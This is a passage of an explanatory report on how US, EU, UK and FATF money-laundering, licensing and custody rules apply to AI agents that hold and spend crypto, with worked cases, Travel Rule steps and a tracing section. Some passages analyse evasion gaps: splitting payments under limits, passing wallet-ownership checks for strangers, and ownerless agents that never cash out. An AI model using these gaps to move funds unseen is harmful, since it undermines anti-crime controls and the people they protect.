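FinCEN says a firm that holds one key of a multi-signature wallet is not a money transmitter if it only adds a second signature to the owner's, because it does not accept and transmit value. The firm is a money transmitter if it records the customer's value as an entry in its own accounts, if the owner does not deal directly with the payment system, or if the firm has total independent control of the value.

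Whether a firm has that control depends on how many keys it holds and how many signatures the wallet requires. Suppose a wallet has n keys and needs t signatures, and the firm holds h of the keys. The firm can move the money alone if h ≥ t, and it can block payments by everyone else if n − h < t. With one key of a two-of-two wallet, the firm can block a payment but cannot make one alone. In a two-of-three wallet, it can do both with two keys and neither with one.

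Similarly, the guidance treats a business as a money transmitter if it accepts customers' crypto and sends it on in a form designed to prevent tracing. Someone who only supplies anonymising software is not a money transmitter, because FinCEN regards selling a tool as ordinary trade. A person who runs the software may be a user or a money transmitter, depending on the purpose of each transaction.

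CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile* (2026) listed the 2013 guidance as still current in June 2026, with the 2019 document as a supplement. On 5 October, FinCEN (2026) withdrew two proposals that would have added duties for financial institutions, one on transactions with self-custodied wallets and one on mixing. Neither proposal would have made an ordinary wallet owner a money transmitter, so the withdrawal leaves the categories unchanged.

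### EU and UK licences

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, known as MiCA, requires authorisation for ten services:

| Kind of work | Services that MiCA lists |
|---|---|
| Holding and sending | Custody and administration; transfers for clients |
| Exchange | Exchange for ordinary money; exchange for other crypto; running a trading platform |
| Handling orders | Executing clients' orders; receiving and passing on orders; placing new crypto with buyers |
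| Investment services | Advice; portfolio management |

MiCA's rules for these providers have applied since 30 December 2024. Firms already operating under national law had a transition period, which ended on 1 July 2026 at the latest. A provider must be a company or a comparable undertaking with a registered office in the EU and at least one director who lives there. Depending on the service, it needs minimum capital of €50,000, €125,000 or €150,000, or a quarter of its previous year's fixed overheads if that is more. Providers must also follow EU money-laundering law.

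MiCA defines custody as safekeeping or controlling clients' crypto, or the means of access to it, such as private keys. This is broader than FinCEN's phrase "total independent control", which matters for wallet firms. MiCA's preamble excludes suppliers of hardware or software for non-custodial wallets, and services that run in a fully decentralised way without any intermediary.

The UK is in transition between two regulatory systems. Under the money-laundering regulations in force since January 2020, crypto exchanges and "custodian wallet providers", which safeguard customers' crypto or private keys, must register with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Crypto exchanges include businesses that arrange exchanges for others or operate machines that carry them out automatically.

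The UK's full licensing system begins on 25 October 2027. It covers issuing stablecoins in the UK, safeguarding crypto, running trading platforms, dealing, arranging deals, and staking (locking up crypto to help run a blockchain in return for rewards). The new definition of safeguarding depends on whether a firm can bring about a transfer of the customer's crypto. Until the new system begins, a UK registration mainly shows that a firm has met the money-laundering standards, and the FCA does not supervise most of the firm's dealings with customers as it does a bank's.

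### What a custodian has to do

MiCA also has the most detailed custody rules of the three. A custodian must sign an agreement with each client, keep a register of what each client owns, and send a statement at least every three months. It must hold clients' crypto apart from its own on the blockchain, and its creditors have no claim on that crypto if it goes bankrupt.

The custodian is liable for crypto or keys lost in an incident attributable to it, up to their market value at the time of the loss. Suppose a hacker breaks into a custodian and takes 55 ether, the amount AIXBT lost, when ether trades at €1,800. The custodian owes the client at most €99,000, even if the price doubles the following week. It owes nothing if it can show the loss happened independently of its service, for example because of a fault in the blockchain.

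These rules protect customers from their custodian much more than from their own agents. If an agent with valid credentials requests a foolish payment and the custodian carries it out correctly, the loss is probably not attributable to the custodian. Lobstar Wilde's owner would therefore have had a weak claim under MiCA.

The US has no single federal rulebook for crypto custodians. New York's financial regulator tells the firms it licenses to keep customers' crypto separate from their own, on the ledger and in their books, and not to use it for their own purposes. The proposed CLARITY Act would set custody standards for exchanges that trade digital commodities. Democrats and a handful of Republicans blocked it in September, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). The 49–50 vote was only on whether to take up the bill,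 which was still pending on 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026).

In 2025, the UK's FCA proposed that custodians hold customers' crypto on trust, so that it legally belongs to the customers, and keep it separate from their own assets.

### When an investment adviser has custody

Investment advisers registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) follow a separate custody rule. An adviser has custody if it holds clients' funds or securities or has "any authority to obtain possession of them", even if it never uses that authority. A general power of attorney over the client's account is enough, as is acting as general partner of a fund.

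An agent's access counts as its adviser's access, since all of the agent's authority comes from the adviser. So an adviser has custody if its agent has a key that can send a client's money to any address, even if the agent has only ever made trades the client wanted.

The SEC explained in 2003 that an adviser does not get custody of a client's assets merely by telling a custodian to carry out trades, because money normally leaves the account only when securities of equal value come in. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is an exchange login that permits trading but not withdrawals. A session key that allows only swaps and returns the proceeds to the same wallet has a similar economic effect, but the SEC has given no such general assurance for wallets.

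In a 2017 letter, SEC staff said that an adviser who can pay a third party the client has named in advance has custody, but may skip the usual surprise inspection if it meets seven conditions. One condition is that the adviser cannot change who receives the money. A developer could write that condition into a smart account by giving the agent a key that can pay only fixed addresses.

An adviser with custody must normally keep the assets with a "qualified custodian", such as a bank or a registered broker. It must also arrange a yearly surprise inspection by an independent accountant. Funds can avoid the inspection by sending investors audited accounts, usually within 120 days of the end of the financial year. In September 2025, SEC staff said they would not object to advisers using certain state-chartered trust companies for crypto. A self-custodied wallet run by the adviser's agent has no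 qualified custodian, so the adviser cannot normally keep a client's tokenised shares there.

The custody rule covers only "funds or securities", so it is unclear whether it applies to bitcoin and other tokens that may be neither. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to all client assets, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Advisers still owe their clients a general duty of care, so giving an agent an unlimited key to a client's bitcoin would be risky even if the custody rule did not apply.

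### Applying the tests to five agents

The table gives the likely results under money-laundering and licensing law.

| Case | Who needs a licence or registration? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent spends its owner's money | Nobody | The owner is not providing a service to anyone |
| An agent pools strangers' money | The operator | The operator manages other people's assets as a business |
| A wallet firm can block the agent's signature but cannot move the money alone | Often nobody in the US; possibly the firm in the EU and UK | The firm lacks sole control but may be safeguarding keys |
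| A developer only publishes code | Nobody | Supplying a tool is different from handling money |
| An agent has no owner | Nobody | No person exists who could register |

### An agent that spends its owner's money

In the earlier example of the agent with $10,000, the principal is buying a service with their own money when the agent rents computers for $2,000, and investing on their own account when it swaps $3,000 of stablecoin for ether. Under FinCEN's guidance and its 2014 rulings, neither transaction is money transmission. FATF's definition and MiCA don't cover them either, because the principal has no customers.

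The view that an agent is merely a "user" of crypto rests on FinCEN's exemption for users. The exemption is less unusual than Allen and colleagues suggest, because a shopper who pays in cash isn't a money transmitter either. They present it as a sign that US regulation has adapted to crypto's ideal of doing without intermediaries.

The legal tests for who counts as a financial intermediary do not depend on how autonomous an agent is. Someone whose simple script forwards customers' payments is an intermediary, but an agent that spends only its principal's money is not, even if it is fully autonomous. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on agents in commerce, instead describes an autonomous financial agent as, among other things, a financial intermediary "bound by regulatory requirements". It also ranks agents on four levels of autonomy, from giving advice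 to managing a whole portfolio under broad goals.

Calling the agent a user is also a mistake, though a less serious one. FinCEN defines a user as a person, and the regulations list individuals, companies, trusts and other bodies with legal personality as persons. In this example the user is the principal, who uses the agent as a tool.

Whether someone counts as a user also depends on the transaction, so the same wallet can play a different role in the next one. Suppose the principal tells the agent to find ways to earn money, and the agent offers to pay other people's suppliers for a 1% fee. A stranger sends it $500, and the agent keeps $5 and forwards $495. It has accepted value from one person and transmitted it to another for profit. If the agent's acts count as the principal's, the principal may have become a money transmitter without knowing it.

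FinCEN wrote its guidance for businesses that people set up on purpose, and did not address an agent that starts one on its own. US law still has no separate category for agents. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026), members of a House committee asked Circle in September what identity controls are needed when software initiates a transaction. A principal can reduce the risk that an agent's transfers count as money transmission by limiting which addresses may pay the agent and which it may pay. A spending cap would not help, since even a small transfer can count.

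### An agent that pools strangers' money

Suppose 200 people each send $500 to a wallet. An operator's agent trades the $100,000, and the operator takes a tenth of any profit. Under FATF's definition, the operator is a VASP because it safeguards and exchanges crypto for others as a business, even if the agent makes every trade.

In the US, FinCEN has long held that a broker is not a money transmitter if it accepts and sends funds solely to carry out a customer's genuine purchase or sale. It becomes one if it also sends the customer's money to someone outside the trade. A pool that only trades and pays each investor back might therefore fall outside money-transmission rules. If the agent can also pay investors' bills from the pool, the rules almost certainly apply.

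Securities law would usually apply to the pool anyway. The US Supreme Court's 1946 *Howey* test covers investments of money in a common enterprise with an expectation of profit from the efforts of others. An operator's argument that software makes no "efforts" is weak when a person chose the strategy, recruited the investors and keeps the agent running. If the operator is a registered adviser to the fund and controls its wallet, the custody rule also applies.

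In the EU, which rules apply depends on whether the operator pools clients' money. MiCA's portfolio management service covers portfolios that a firm manages client by client. Two hundred separate wallets, each with its own mandate, would fit. A single pool would more likely be an alternative investment fund, whose manager needs authorisation or registration under a different EU law.

UK law on collective investment schemes covers property of any kind, including crypto. It applies when investors lack day-to-day control and the operator either pools their contributions and profits or manages the property as a whole. Running such a scheme already requires FCA permission, before the 2027 regime takes effect.

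### A wallet firm that can block the signature

Firms that sign for agents are the hardest of the five cases to classify. If a Circle customer really controls one of the two key shares, Circle resembles FinCEN's example of a company that adds a second signature. Circle can refuse a payment, but that is different from accepting and transmitting one.

Coinbase's server wallets are further from that example, because the customer has only the Wallet Secret, not a share of the key, and deals with Coinbase's system more than with the blockchain. FinCEN treats a customer's lack of direct dealing with the blockchain as a reason to classify a firm as a money transmitter. Coinbase can best reply that it lacks independent control because its sealed hardware will not sign without the customer's secret. The strength of that argument depends on whether Coinbase could change the hardware's program or reset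 the secret by itself, and a promise not to do so would not be enough.

Outside the US, the firm has a weaker case that it is not a regulated business. FATF's 2021 guidance warns that requiring several signatures does not by itself show that no single firm has control. MiCA covers safekeeping the means of access to crypto, which seems to include storing an encrypted private key on a firm's servers. The UK's current rules also mention safeguarding private keys. The new UK test may be more favorable to a firm that can veto a transfer but cannot bring one about.

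Coinbase and Circle are already regulated for other services, so they have compliance departments whether or not the rules cover this one. A start-up with no other business has more to gain from designing its product to fall outside the rules. The firm best placed to stop a suspicious payment may therefore have no duty to look for one. It also has an incentive not to take enough control to recover a customer's money, because it could then lose its exemption.

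The x402 facilitator, which submits payments it cannot redirect, raises a similar problem. In the US it could rely on an exemption for companies that only provide communication or network services to money transmitters, or argue that it never accepts value. FATF's idea of active facilitation gives regulators stronger grounds for covering it, especially when one company handles most of a network's payments.

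### A developer who only publishes code

Suppose a developer posts an agent's code online, and 500 people run it on their own computers with their own keys. The developer receives no money and cannot stop or redirect a payment. Under FinCEN's 2019 guidance, creating such an application does not make someone a money transmitter, even if its purpose is financial. FATF says its standards do not apply to software. MiCA excludes non-custodial wallet software, which suggests that it would not cover this developer either.

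The answer changes if the developer runs the code for the 500 people and holds their keys, because that makes the developer a custodian. A developer who keeps the power to change the program's fees or replace its code may also have enough influence for FATF to treat them as responsible, even if the source code is public.

According to PYMNTS's *CFTC Frees Non-Custodial Software Developers From Broker Rules* (2026), staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives, issued a no-action position in September for providers of "passive software". This means that the staff will not recommend enforcement against firms that meet its terms. The position does not change the law, and it covers only broker registration, so it gives no protection against a charge of unlicensed money transmission.

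Prosecutors have brought that charge against people who built crypto software, so developers want Congress to settle the matter. The version of the CLARITY Act that the House passed in 2025 would protect developers who do not control users' funds. While the bill is pending, they must rely on guidance that FinCEN can change and that a court may read differently.

### An agent with no owner

An agent can lose its owner by accident, for instance if its operator dies and the server bill is still paid automatically. A developer can also create an ownerless agent deliberately, using sealed hardware. Unlike a bank account, a blockchain address does not have to belong to anybody. Allen and colleagues say one attraction of crypto for agents is that it avoids the "human-ownership model" of traditional finance.

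If the agent only spends what it earns, it needs no licence that a human doing the same would need, because a human would need none. A person who swapped tokens for 1,000 strangers and charged each a fee would be a VASP under FATF's definition and an exchanger under FinCEN's, and would need authorisation in the EU. The gap appears when the agent provides this service, because the agent is not a person and no person is running the business.

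FinCEN's regulations apply the term "money transmitter" to persons. Read literally, one passage in its 2019 guidance would include software, because it says that when a decentralised application transmits money, the definition will apply to the application, its owners or operators, or both. But the guidance creates no new requirements, so it cannot extend the term to software. A capable agent could probably fill in the registration form and check its customers' documents, but there would be nobody to hold responsible if it lied on the form.

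FATF's definition also leaves a smaller gap in who counts as a customer. A VASP acts for "another natural or legal person", so a company that served only ownerless agents could claim to have no customers in the legal sense. That would be hard to defend, because the company would have to show that no person owned or controlled any of the agents.

If an agent operates inside a company, the company is a legal person and can, at least on paper, be a VASP or a money transmitter even if the agent makes every decision. An owner also does not escape the definition by hiding. FATF says its standards cover DeFi services whose controllers cannot be identified, although states may in practice have to treat these services as unregulated. It says truly decentralised services fall outside the standards. An exchange that receives a payment from an unfamiliar address cannot tell from the ledger whether the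 agent behind it has a hidden owner or no owner.

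## Identity checks where agents meet regulated firms

An exchange has to know its own customers, monitor their activity, and collect some details about the other party when a customer sends or receives crypto. It doesn't have to find out who is behind every unfamiliar address on the ledger. An agent's principal therefore faces a full identity check when opening an account at the exchange, but an agent whose principal isn't a customer may face a brief check or none when it pays someone who is.

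### Who is the customer?

The customer is the person or company that holds the account, even if an agent gives all the instructions. *Crypto Asset Wallet Due Diligence in the Era of AI* (Lazard, Favaedi and Gerken, 2026), a guide from the consultancy Crowe, advises firms not to view the AI tool itself as the customer. This is only advice, and Crowe sells compliance reviews, but it fits the law. An agent has no passport, date of birth or entry in a company register to check.

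The guide lists the four duties in FinCEN's due diligence rule:

- identify customers and verify their identity
- do the same for the people who own or control a company that opens an account
- understand what the customer wants the account for
- monitor the account and keep the information up to date

This rule binds banks and securities brokers, among others. Most US crypto exchanges are money transmitters, which must verify their customers' identities but have no equivalent federal duty to identify the owners of companies that open accounts.

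Several parties may seem to be the customer when an agent is involved. For example, a software company might run an agent for a shopkeeper, with money provided by the shopkeeper's sister.

| Candidate | What the exchange can verify | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | That it can sign with a particular key | Every person involved |
| The deployer (the software company) | The company's registration and owners, and the agent's permissions | Whose money the agent is spending |
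| The funder (the sister) | Her identity and where the money came from | Who directs the agent now |
| The real owner (the shopkeeper) | The shopkeeper's identity and reasons for using the agent | Whether the software company can change what the agent does |

FATF's standards require a firm to identify both its customer and the "beneficial owner", the human being who ultimately owns or controls the customer, or for whom somebody carries out a transaction. If the software company opens the account, the exchange should therefore identify the company, its owners and the shopkeeper. It may also ask about the sister, as the source of the money. If the shopkeeper opens the account and gives the agent access, the exchange may never hear of the software company.

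The standards also tell firms to identify any person who acts for a customer and to check that person's authority. This covers an employee or a lawyer, but an AI agent is not a person, so a firm could leave the agent unchecked without breaking the letter of the rule. Lazard and colleagues propose that firms ask the customer what the agent may do, who sets its limits, whether a human can override it, and whether it leaves an audit trail. They suggest that payments started by AI, regular use of self-custodied wallets or unclear control of a wallet could each justify a closer check.

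These questions are sensible, but the answers can go out of date within minutes if a principal raises a spending cap or swaps one model for another. A customer can also choose not to mention the agent. Traders have connected simple bots to exchanges for years, so automated orders are weak evidence that a customer is using an AI agent.

Some account holders secretly serve other people. FATF (2026) describes offshore exchanges that pose as ordinary retail customers to open accounts at licensed exchanges, then put through far more money than such a customer would. The operator of an agent that trades for 200 strangers could open an account the same way. The exchange would have verified the operator's identity but would know nothing about those 200 people.

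Monitoring the account might catch this, but legitimate agents can look suspicious too. In a French case in FATF's March report on stablecoins, a crypto firm noticed a customer sending small, frequent payments to the same outside wallet for no obvious reason. In an Indian case, several customers of an exchange had logged in from the same device, and the investigation led to people working in scam compounds in Southeast Asia. An agent that buys data for a cent at a time also makes small, frequent payments, and the agents of a thousand unrelated customers may run on one cloud company's machines. Existing alerts will flag many of these agents, but a firm that loosens them will miss some criminals. The French firm had stronger evidence than the payment pattern, because the receiving wallet was directly linked to addresses sanctioned for terrorist financing.

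### What issuers and payment firms check

A stablecoin issuer's direct customers are usually exchanges and other institutions. An agent that receives USDC from another wallet has no relationship with Circle, the issuer, unless it uses Circle's wallet service.

In June, five US federal agencies asked for comments on a proposal to make certain stablecoin issuers run a customer identification programme (PYMNTS, *Federal Agencies Propose Identity Verification Rule for Stablecoin Issuers*, 2026). The agencies limited the duty to issuers' direct customers and provisionally rejected "global" due diligence on every token holder, which they considered unfeasible (Sanneh, *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*, 2026). In August, regulators were still working out how identification rules should apply to tokens that pass through several wallets before anyone redeems them (PYMNTS,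 *Stablecoin KYC Debate Moves to Exchanges and Wallets*, 2026).

When a payment firm accepts stablecoins for a website, its customer is usually the website's owner, so it verifies the owner. The agent is only the other party to the payment, and how much the firm must learn about it depends mainly on the Travel Rule.

### The Travel Rule, step by step

Suppose a customer of Exchange A wants to send $4,000 in stablecoins to a supplier with an account at Exchange B.

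1. The customer gives Exchange A the supplier's name and blockchain address. Exchange A has already verified the customer's identity.
2. Exchange A works out whether another regulated firm controls that address. The ledger doesn't show this, so the exchange asks the customer and may consult a commercial database of known addresses.
3. Exchange A checks both names against sanctions lists.
4. Exchange A sends Exchange B both names, both wallet addresses or account numbers, and a further detail about the sender, such as a home address. It uses a private messaging system because anyone can read the ledger.
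5. Exchange A signs the transfer, and the network adds it to the ledger.
6. Exchange B compares the supplier's name with its own records, checks the sender against sanctions lists, and credits the supplier's account. If details are missing, it can ask for them, hold the money or send it back.

Both exchanges keep the information, normally for at least five years, so the police can request it. FATF lets countries set a threshold of up to $1,000 or €1,000. Below it, firms still collect names and wallet addresses but only have to verify them if they suspect a crime. The US threshold for passing on information is $3,000. The EU has no minimum for transfers between crypto firms.

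If the supplier uses a self-custodied wallet instead, Exchange A can still ask its customer for the supplier's name, but there is no firm at the other end to receive the details or confirm the name.

When both wallets are self-custodied, there is no firm to carry out any of the six steps. The EU's regulation expressly excludes person-to-person transfers that involve no crypto firm. Two agents could choose to exchange their principals' names, but nobody would have to check the names.

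Exchanges can trace some payments beyond their own customers. If money moves from Exchange A through four agents' wallets to Exchange B, both exchanges can follow it on the ledger, but each has a verified name only for its own customer and may not know that the other exchange is involved. FATF warns that firms have limited ability to monitor or report payments several wallets away.

### The EU's €1,000 rule and the 2027 regulation

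The EU's Travel Rule for crypto has applied since 30 December 2024. When a customer sends crypto to a self-custodied wallet or receives it from one, the crypto firm must collect details of both parties. If the transfer exceeds €1,000, the firm must also assess whether its customer owns or controls that wallet.

The European Banking Authority's guidelines suggest several ways for a firm to check that a customer owns a wallet. The firm can ask the customer to send a tiny, agreed amount from the wallet, or to sign a message with its private key. An agent with the key could pass either test in seconds. Passing shows that someone who can use the key is cooperating with the customer, but not that the customer has the key, let alone the only copy. An agent could charge strangers a dollar each to sign these messages, and every stranger would appear to own the agent's wallet.

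The firm may still make the transfer if the wallet belongs to someone else, but it must weigh the risk and choose a response, such as identifying the other party, asking where the money came from, or monitoring the customer more closely. Singapore is stricter. According to FATF, the measures it expects of crypto firms include allowing transfers only to and from a customer's own self-custodied wallets. An agent there might have to move money to its principal's wallet first and pay a supplier from that wallet, where no firm would see who the supplier was.

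Recording who sent a very small payment may cost more than the payment is worth. The EU sets no minimum payment size for collecting names, so unless an exemption applies, a payment firm that accepts one-cent payments for a weather site may have to record the sender of each one.

The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation applies directly in every member state from 10 July 2027. Crypto firms will have to carry out full due diligence on one-off customers for transactions of €1,000 or more, and verify their identity for smaller ones. Minto and colleagues explain that the regulation also bans crypto firms from providing anonymous accounts or wallets and from helping customers hide transactions, for example with coins designed for that purpose.

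Self-custodied wallets remain legal, but crypto firms must assess and respond to the risk of transfers to and from them. The regulation requires no checks on payments between two such wallets.

### The US rule that FinCEN withdrew

In December 2020, FinCEN proposed rules for transactions between regulated firms' customers and self-custodied wallets. Banks and money services businesses, the federal category that includes money transmitters, would have had to report such transactions if they exceeded $10,000, individually or combined, according to FinCEN's *Requirements for Certain Transactions Involving Convertible Virtual Currency or Digital Assets* (2021). For transactions above $3,000, they would have had to record the other party's name and physical address, as the consultancy K2 Integrity explained at the time.

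A customer who bought something from an ownerless agent, or sent money straight to a smart contract, could not have supplied a name or physical address for the recipient. Firms might have refused such transfers, which would have kept some crime out of the regulated system but also blocked much ordinary use of DeFi.

The proposal never took effect. CryptoSlate notes that the US Treasury's regulatory agenda already listed it as withdrawn in April 2024, which explains why some accounts give that date. The formal withdrawal in October 2026 was part of the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda, and FinCEN announced no replacement. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that the bureau has also dropped another plan from 2020, which would have applied the Travel Rule to crypto more explicitly and cut its threshold for cross-border payments to $250.

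Two proposals on stablecoin issuers, from April and June 2026, are the closest thing to a successor, but they cover issuers' own duties and don't require exchanges to identify the owner of an unfamiliar wallet. US exchanges must still verify their own customers, report suspicious activity and comply with sanctions. A cautious exchange may ask who controls a wallet, but no federal rule generally requires it to.

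### How widely countries apply the Travel Rule

The earlier figure of 83% of jurisdictions having Travel Rule legislation makes coverage look wider than it is. It represents 91 of the 109 jurisdictions that answered the question in FATF's 2026 survey. FATF did not ask this question of governments that ban crypto firms or have not decided what to do about them, and 58 of the 205 jurisdictions in its network did not respond to the survey. The 91 jurisdictions make up 44% of the network.

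The share of responding jurisdictions with legislation rose from 73% to 83% in a year, partly because fewer jurisdictions responded. The number with legislation rose only from 85 to 91, and 91 would have been 78% of the previous year's 117 respondents.

FATF reports in its summary that "almost half" of the jurisdictions with Travel Rule legislation have taken no supervisory or enforcement action on it, but its detailed text puts the number at 55 of 91, or 60%. FATF does not explain the difference. It suggests that enforcement lags because many of the laws are new and supervisors may be helping firms comply before punishing them.

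Governments reported all these figures themselves, and nobody independently checked them. In its formal country assessments, FATF found that only 43 of 149 jurisdictions met or mostly met the criterion that includes the Travel Rule. That criterion also covers other preventive measures, and some assessments date from 2020, so the gap between 43 and 91 partly reflects laws passed since. Even so, an exchange that sends the required details abroad often has no good reason to expect that a supervisor will make the receiving firm use them.

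### What FATF found about wallet-to-wallet payments

The Travel Rule binds firms, so better enforcement would not help with payments between self-custodied wallets. FATF's March report calls these payments a key vulnerability of stablecoins. It says "a significant proportion" of illicit stablecoin transactions go through self-custodied wallets, but gives no number.

In the July survey, 58 of the 66 jurisdictions that rated the risk of such payments called it high, but only 31 of 133 said they collected and assessed data on them.

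Most of the remedies in the March report apply where a wallet meets a regulated firm. Some exchanges limit how much customers can send to self-custodied wallets, or verify who owns the wallet first. Some countries refuse licences to platforms that allow such transfers. Germany licensed a euro stablecoin issuer on condition that it verifies the wallet owner's identity before any redemption to a self-custodied wallet. None of these measures affects what two agents do with the tokens while they are held outside regulated firms.

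An issuer can program a token with an allow-list, so that only approved addresses can hold, send or receive it. The issuer approves an address only after someone has identified its owner. A Swiss financial institution plans to issue a Swiss franc stablecoin this way. Banks and crypto firms would verify the owners of self-custodied wallets, and the token's contract would reject payments to any address not on the list. A principal could register an agent's wallet under their own name, and the agent could then pay any other registered wallet without a new check for each payment.

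The Swiss plan suggests that identifying every holder is technically possible, at least for a new coin with few users. The US agencies' objection is stronger for a dollar token already in millions of wallets worldwide. FATF notes that issuers more often use deny-lists, which block particular addresses, and that allow-lists may drive away people who want privacy. An allow-list also shows only who registered a wallet, so the token will still move if the owner later gives the key to a stranger's agent.

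### Do stricter rules push criminals towards self-custody?

Drawing privacy-minded users away from a coin is a small example of the "waterbed effect" that Minto and colleagues expect across all payment methods. They reason that criminals choose a method by comparing the chance of getting caught and the penalty under each.

A simple formula makes the argument easier to test. Let the expected cost of a payment be p × L + c, where p is the chance of getting caught, L is the loss if that happens, and c is the cost and trouble of using the method. Take a criminal who wants to move $100,000 and would lose all of it if caught:

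- Through a bank, with p = 10% and c close to zero, the expected cost is $10,000.
- Through self-custodied crypto, with p = 2% and c = $9,000 for brokers' fees and delays, it is $11,000.

The criminal uses the bank. If banks improve and p rises to 15%, the bank route costs $15,000 and the criminal switches to crypto. But if brokers charged $14,000, crypto would cost $16,000 and the criminal would stay with the bank. These invented numbers illustrate why stricter rules move money only when the alternative is cheap enough. Minto and colleagues deliberately leave out convenience, speed and financial cost, which together make up c, so their framework can predict the direction of a shift but not its size.

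The best evidence for the effect comes from within crypto. FATF describes a Cambodian financial conglomerate that laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025. After a stablecoin issuer froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to the group, it launched its own dollar stablecoin and advertised it as impossible to freeze. FATF sees a direct causal link between the freeze and the launch. This is one case, and launching a coin is easier than getting people to accept it, but it fits the waterbed argument. FATF also says in its March report that freezes of USDT in 2025 "may encourage" Iranian organisations under sanctions to move to DAI, which has no freeze function, though this is a forecast rather than an observed shift.

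The overall pattern of crypto crime suggests the opposite, since most of the illicit volume is in stablecoins despite the risk of a freeze. FATF reports that the unlicensed brokers who turn criminals' crypto into cash typically demand stablecoins. In the formula, a coin that no broker wants has a very high c. FATF also finds that terrorist groups and drug traffickers use crypto alongside older methods, so growth in illicit crypto doesn't necessarily mean that money has left cash or banks.

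None of this tests whether cash limits or tighter bank checks move money into self-custody. The EU-wide cash limit doesn't apply until July 2027, so it can't have produced much of a shift yet. National rules offer a better test because France has long capped most cash payments to businesses at €1,000, while Germany has had no general cap. A researcher could compare how illicit crypto use changed in each country when the rules changed, but this would be very difficult because a blockchain address doesn't show its user's country.

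There is good reason to think that sophisticated criminals look for ways around particular controls, but much less reason to think that stricter rules elsewhere will push large amounts of money into self-custody. The push may be stronger for honest developers. Minto and colleagues point out that lawful users also choose less monitored methods, for the sake of privacy. A developer who faces a long questionnaire about an agent can avoid further questions by withdrawing the money and pasting a private key into a server, with almost no expense, effort or penalty.

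Minto and colleagues suggest a common transaction limit for cash and self-custodied crypto, perhaps written into smart contracts. They acknowledge that people can split payments to stay under a limit. Agents would make splitting trivial. With a limit of €10,000 per payment, an agent could send €50,000 in six parts. If the limit applied to each wallet per day, the agent could create more wallets. A limit would work much better on tokens with an allow-list, because the issuer could apply it to each identified owner.

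### Counting the checks in the $10,000 example

In the earlier example, a principal withdrew $10,000 in stablecoins to an agent's wallet, and the agent made four payments. Suppose the wallet is self-custodied and the principal also owns the exchange account that receives the last $4,000.

| Transfer | In the EU | In the US |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 from the exchange to the agent's wallet | The exchange must assess whether the principal controls the wallet | The exchange knows the principal but generally need not check who controls the wallet |
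| $2,000 for computing | A check only if a crypto firm receives the money for the seller | A payment firm would know the seller, not necessarily the agent's principal |
| $3,000 swap on a decentralised exchange | Usually no check | Usually no check |
| $1,000 to another agent's wallet | No check | No check |
| $4,000 from the agent's wallet to an exchange | The exchange must assess whether its customer controls the wallet | The exchange knows its customer but generally need not check who controls the wallet |

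In the EU, two of the five transfers trigger a wallet check, and the payment for computing may also trigger one. In the US, the same two transfers pass through an exchange that has verified its customer, but the exchange does not have to check the wallet. None of the five leads to a full exchange of Travel Rule details, because none has a regulated firm at both ends.

FinCEN's abandoned proposal would also have required records of the $10,000 and $4,000 transfers. It would not have required a report on the $10,000 withdrawal by itself, because the reporting requirement would have covered only amounts above $10,000.

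The two exchange transfers carry $14,000 of the $20,000 moved, so the wallet checks cover most of the value. But if the agent bought its $2,000 of computing in one-cent purchases, it would make 200,000 of them, and the checks would apply to only two of 200,004 transfers.

The result also depends on who holds the key. If the agent uses a wallet firm that EU regulators treat as a custodian, all five transfers involve a regulated firm, instead of only two. The wallet firm would have to identify the principal and collect details of the other party to each payment, and the transfers to and from the exchange would trigger the full Travel Rule. The legal status of firms that sign for agents is unsettled, so it is unclear whether these requirements apply.

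### An agent that never cashes out

An agent that earns and spends stablecoins may never need an exchange. It could sell translations to other agents, pay for computing and data in the same coins, and keep the rest in its wallet. If its first funds also came from a customer, it doesn't need an on-ramp either, and no regulated firm will have checked who its principal is.

Several companies are building payment systems that would suit such an agent. Mao and colleagues describe one, the Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo. An agent can lock up money once and then pay with signed vouchers that aren't recorded individually on the ledger. An outsider may see only the deposit and the final settlement, and learn less about what the agent bought than from separate payments. But such systems can also bring back an intermediary. Another protocol, from the crypto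 exchange OKX, uses a broker that checks the buyer's credentials and submits the payments, and a regulator could try to require that broker to check identities.

An agent that pays for computing in stablecoins would still leave some trace through its supplier. The computing company has to pay for electricity, wages and taxes, mostly in ordinary money. When it sells the stablecoins, the exchange verifies the company and may ask where the coins came from. The company can then hand over its customer records, but money-laundering rules generally don't require a seller of computing to verify its customers, so those records might hold only an email address and a wallet address. The police could also ask the company for login records, or ask it to shut down the agent's machines.

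Investigators would lose even this if the suppliers were also software that never cashed out, but every physical input ultimately comes from a business with bills to pay. The study of x402 payments on Base could trace little money to independent sellers, which suggests that few businesses currently sell to agents on any scale.

An identity check requires a person to come forward, and if an agent has enough income and doesn't need a bank, its principal has no reason to do so. The issuer could still freeze the agent's coins, since a freeze requires only an address, and sanctions would still bind the people who dealt with the agent.

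## Tracing and freezing: what mixers and fast transfers can hide

Before an issuer can freeze an agent's coins, investigators have to find the addresses that hold them. They do this by following the trail of transfers on the public ledger, which sometimes also leads to a person. Thieves try to break the trail with mixers or move the money before anyone can react.

### From an address to a name

Investigators start by grouping addresses that seem to have the same owner. A bitcoin transaction can spend coins from several addresses, and each address needs its own signature, so whoever makes the payment probably controls them all. An Ethereum transaction has a single sender, so investigators look for other signs, such as wallets that received their first funds from the same place or that pay into the same account at an exchange.

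They then try to label the groups. Analytics companies such as Chainalysis, Elliptic and TRM Labs sell databases that match addresses with exchanges, mixers and known criminals. The labels come from court papers, addresses that services publish, and small test payments.

When an address is labelled as an exchange's, the police know whom to ask for a name. Suppose the second agent in the earlier example sends an exchange $600 of the $1,000 it received from the first. The ledger shows the transfer, a database shows that the receiving address belongs to the exchange, and the exchange's records show whose account it credited. That person may be the agent's principal, or only a supplier who can describe the customer.

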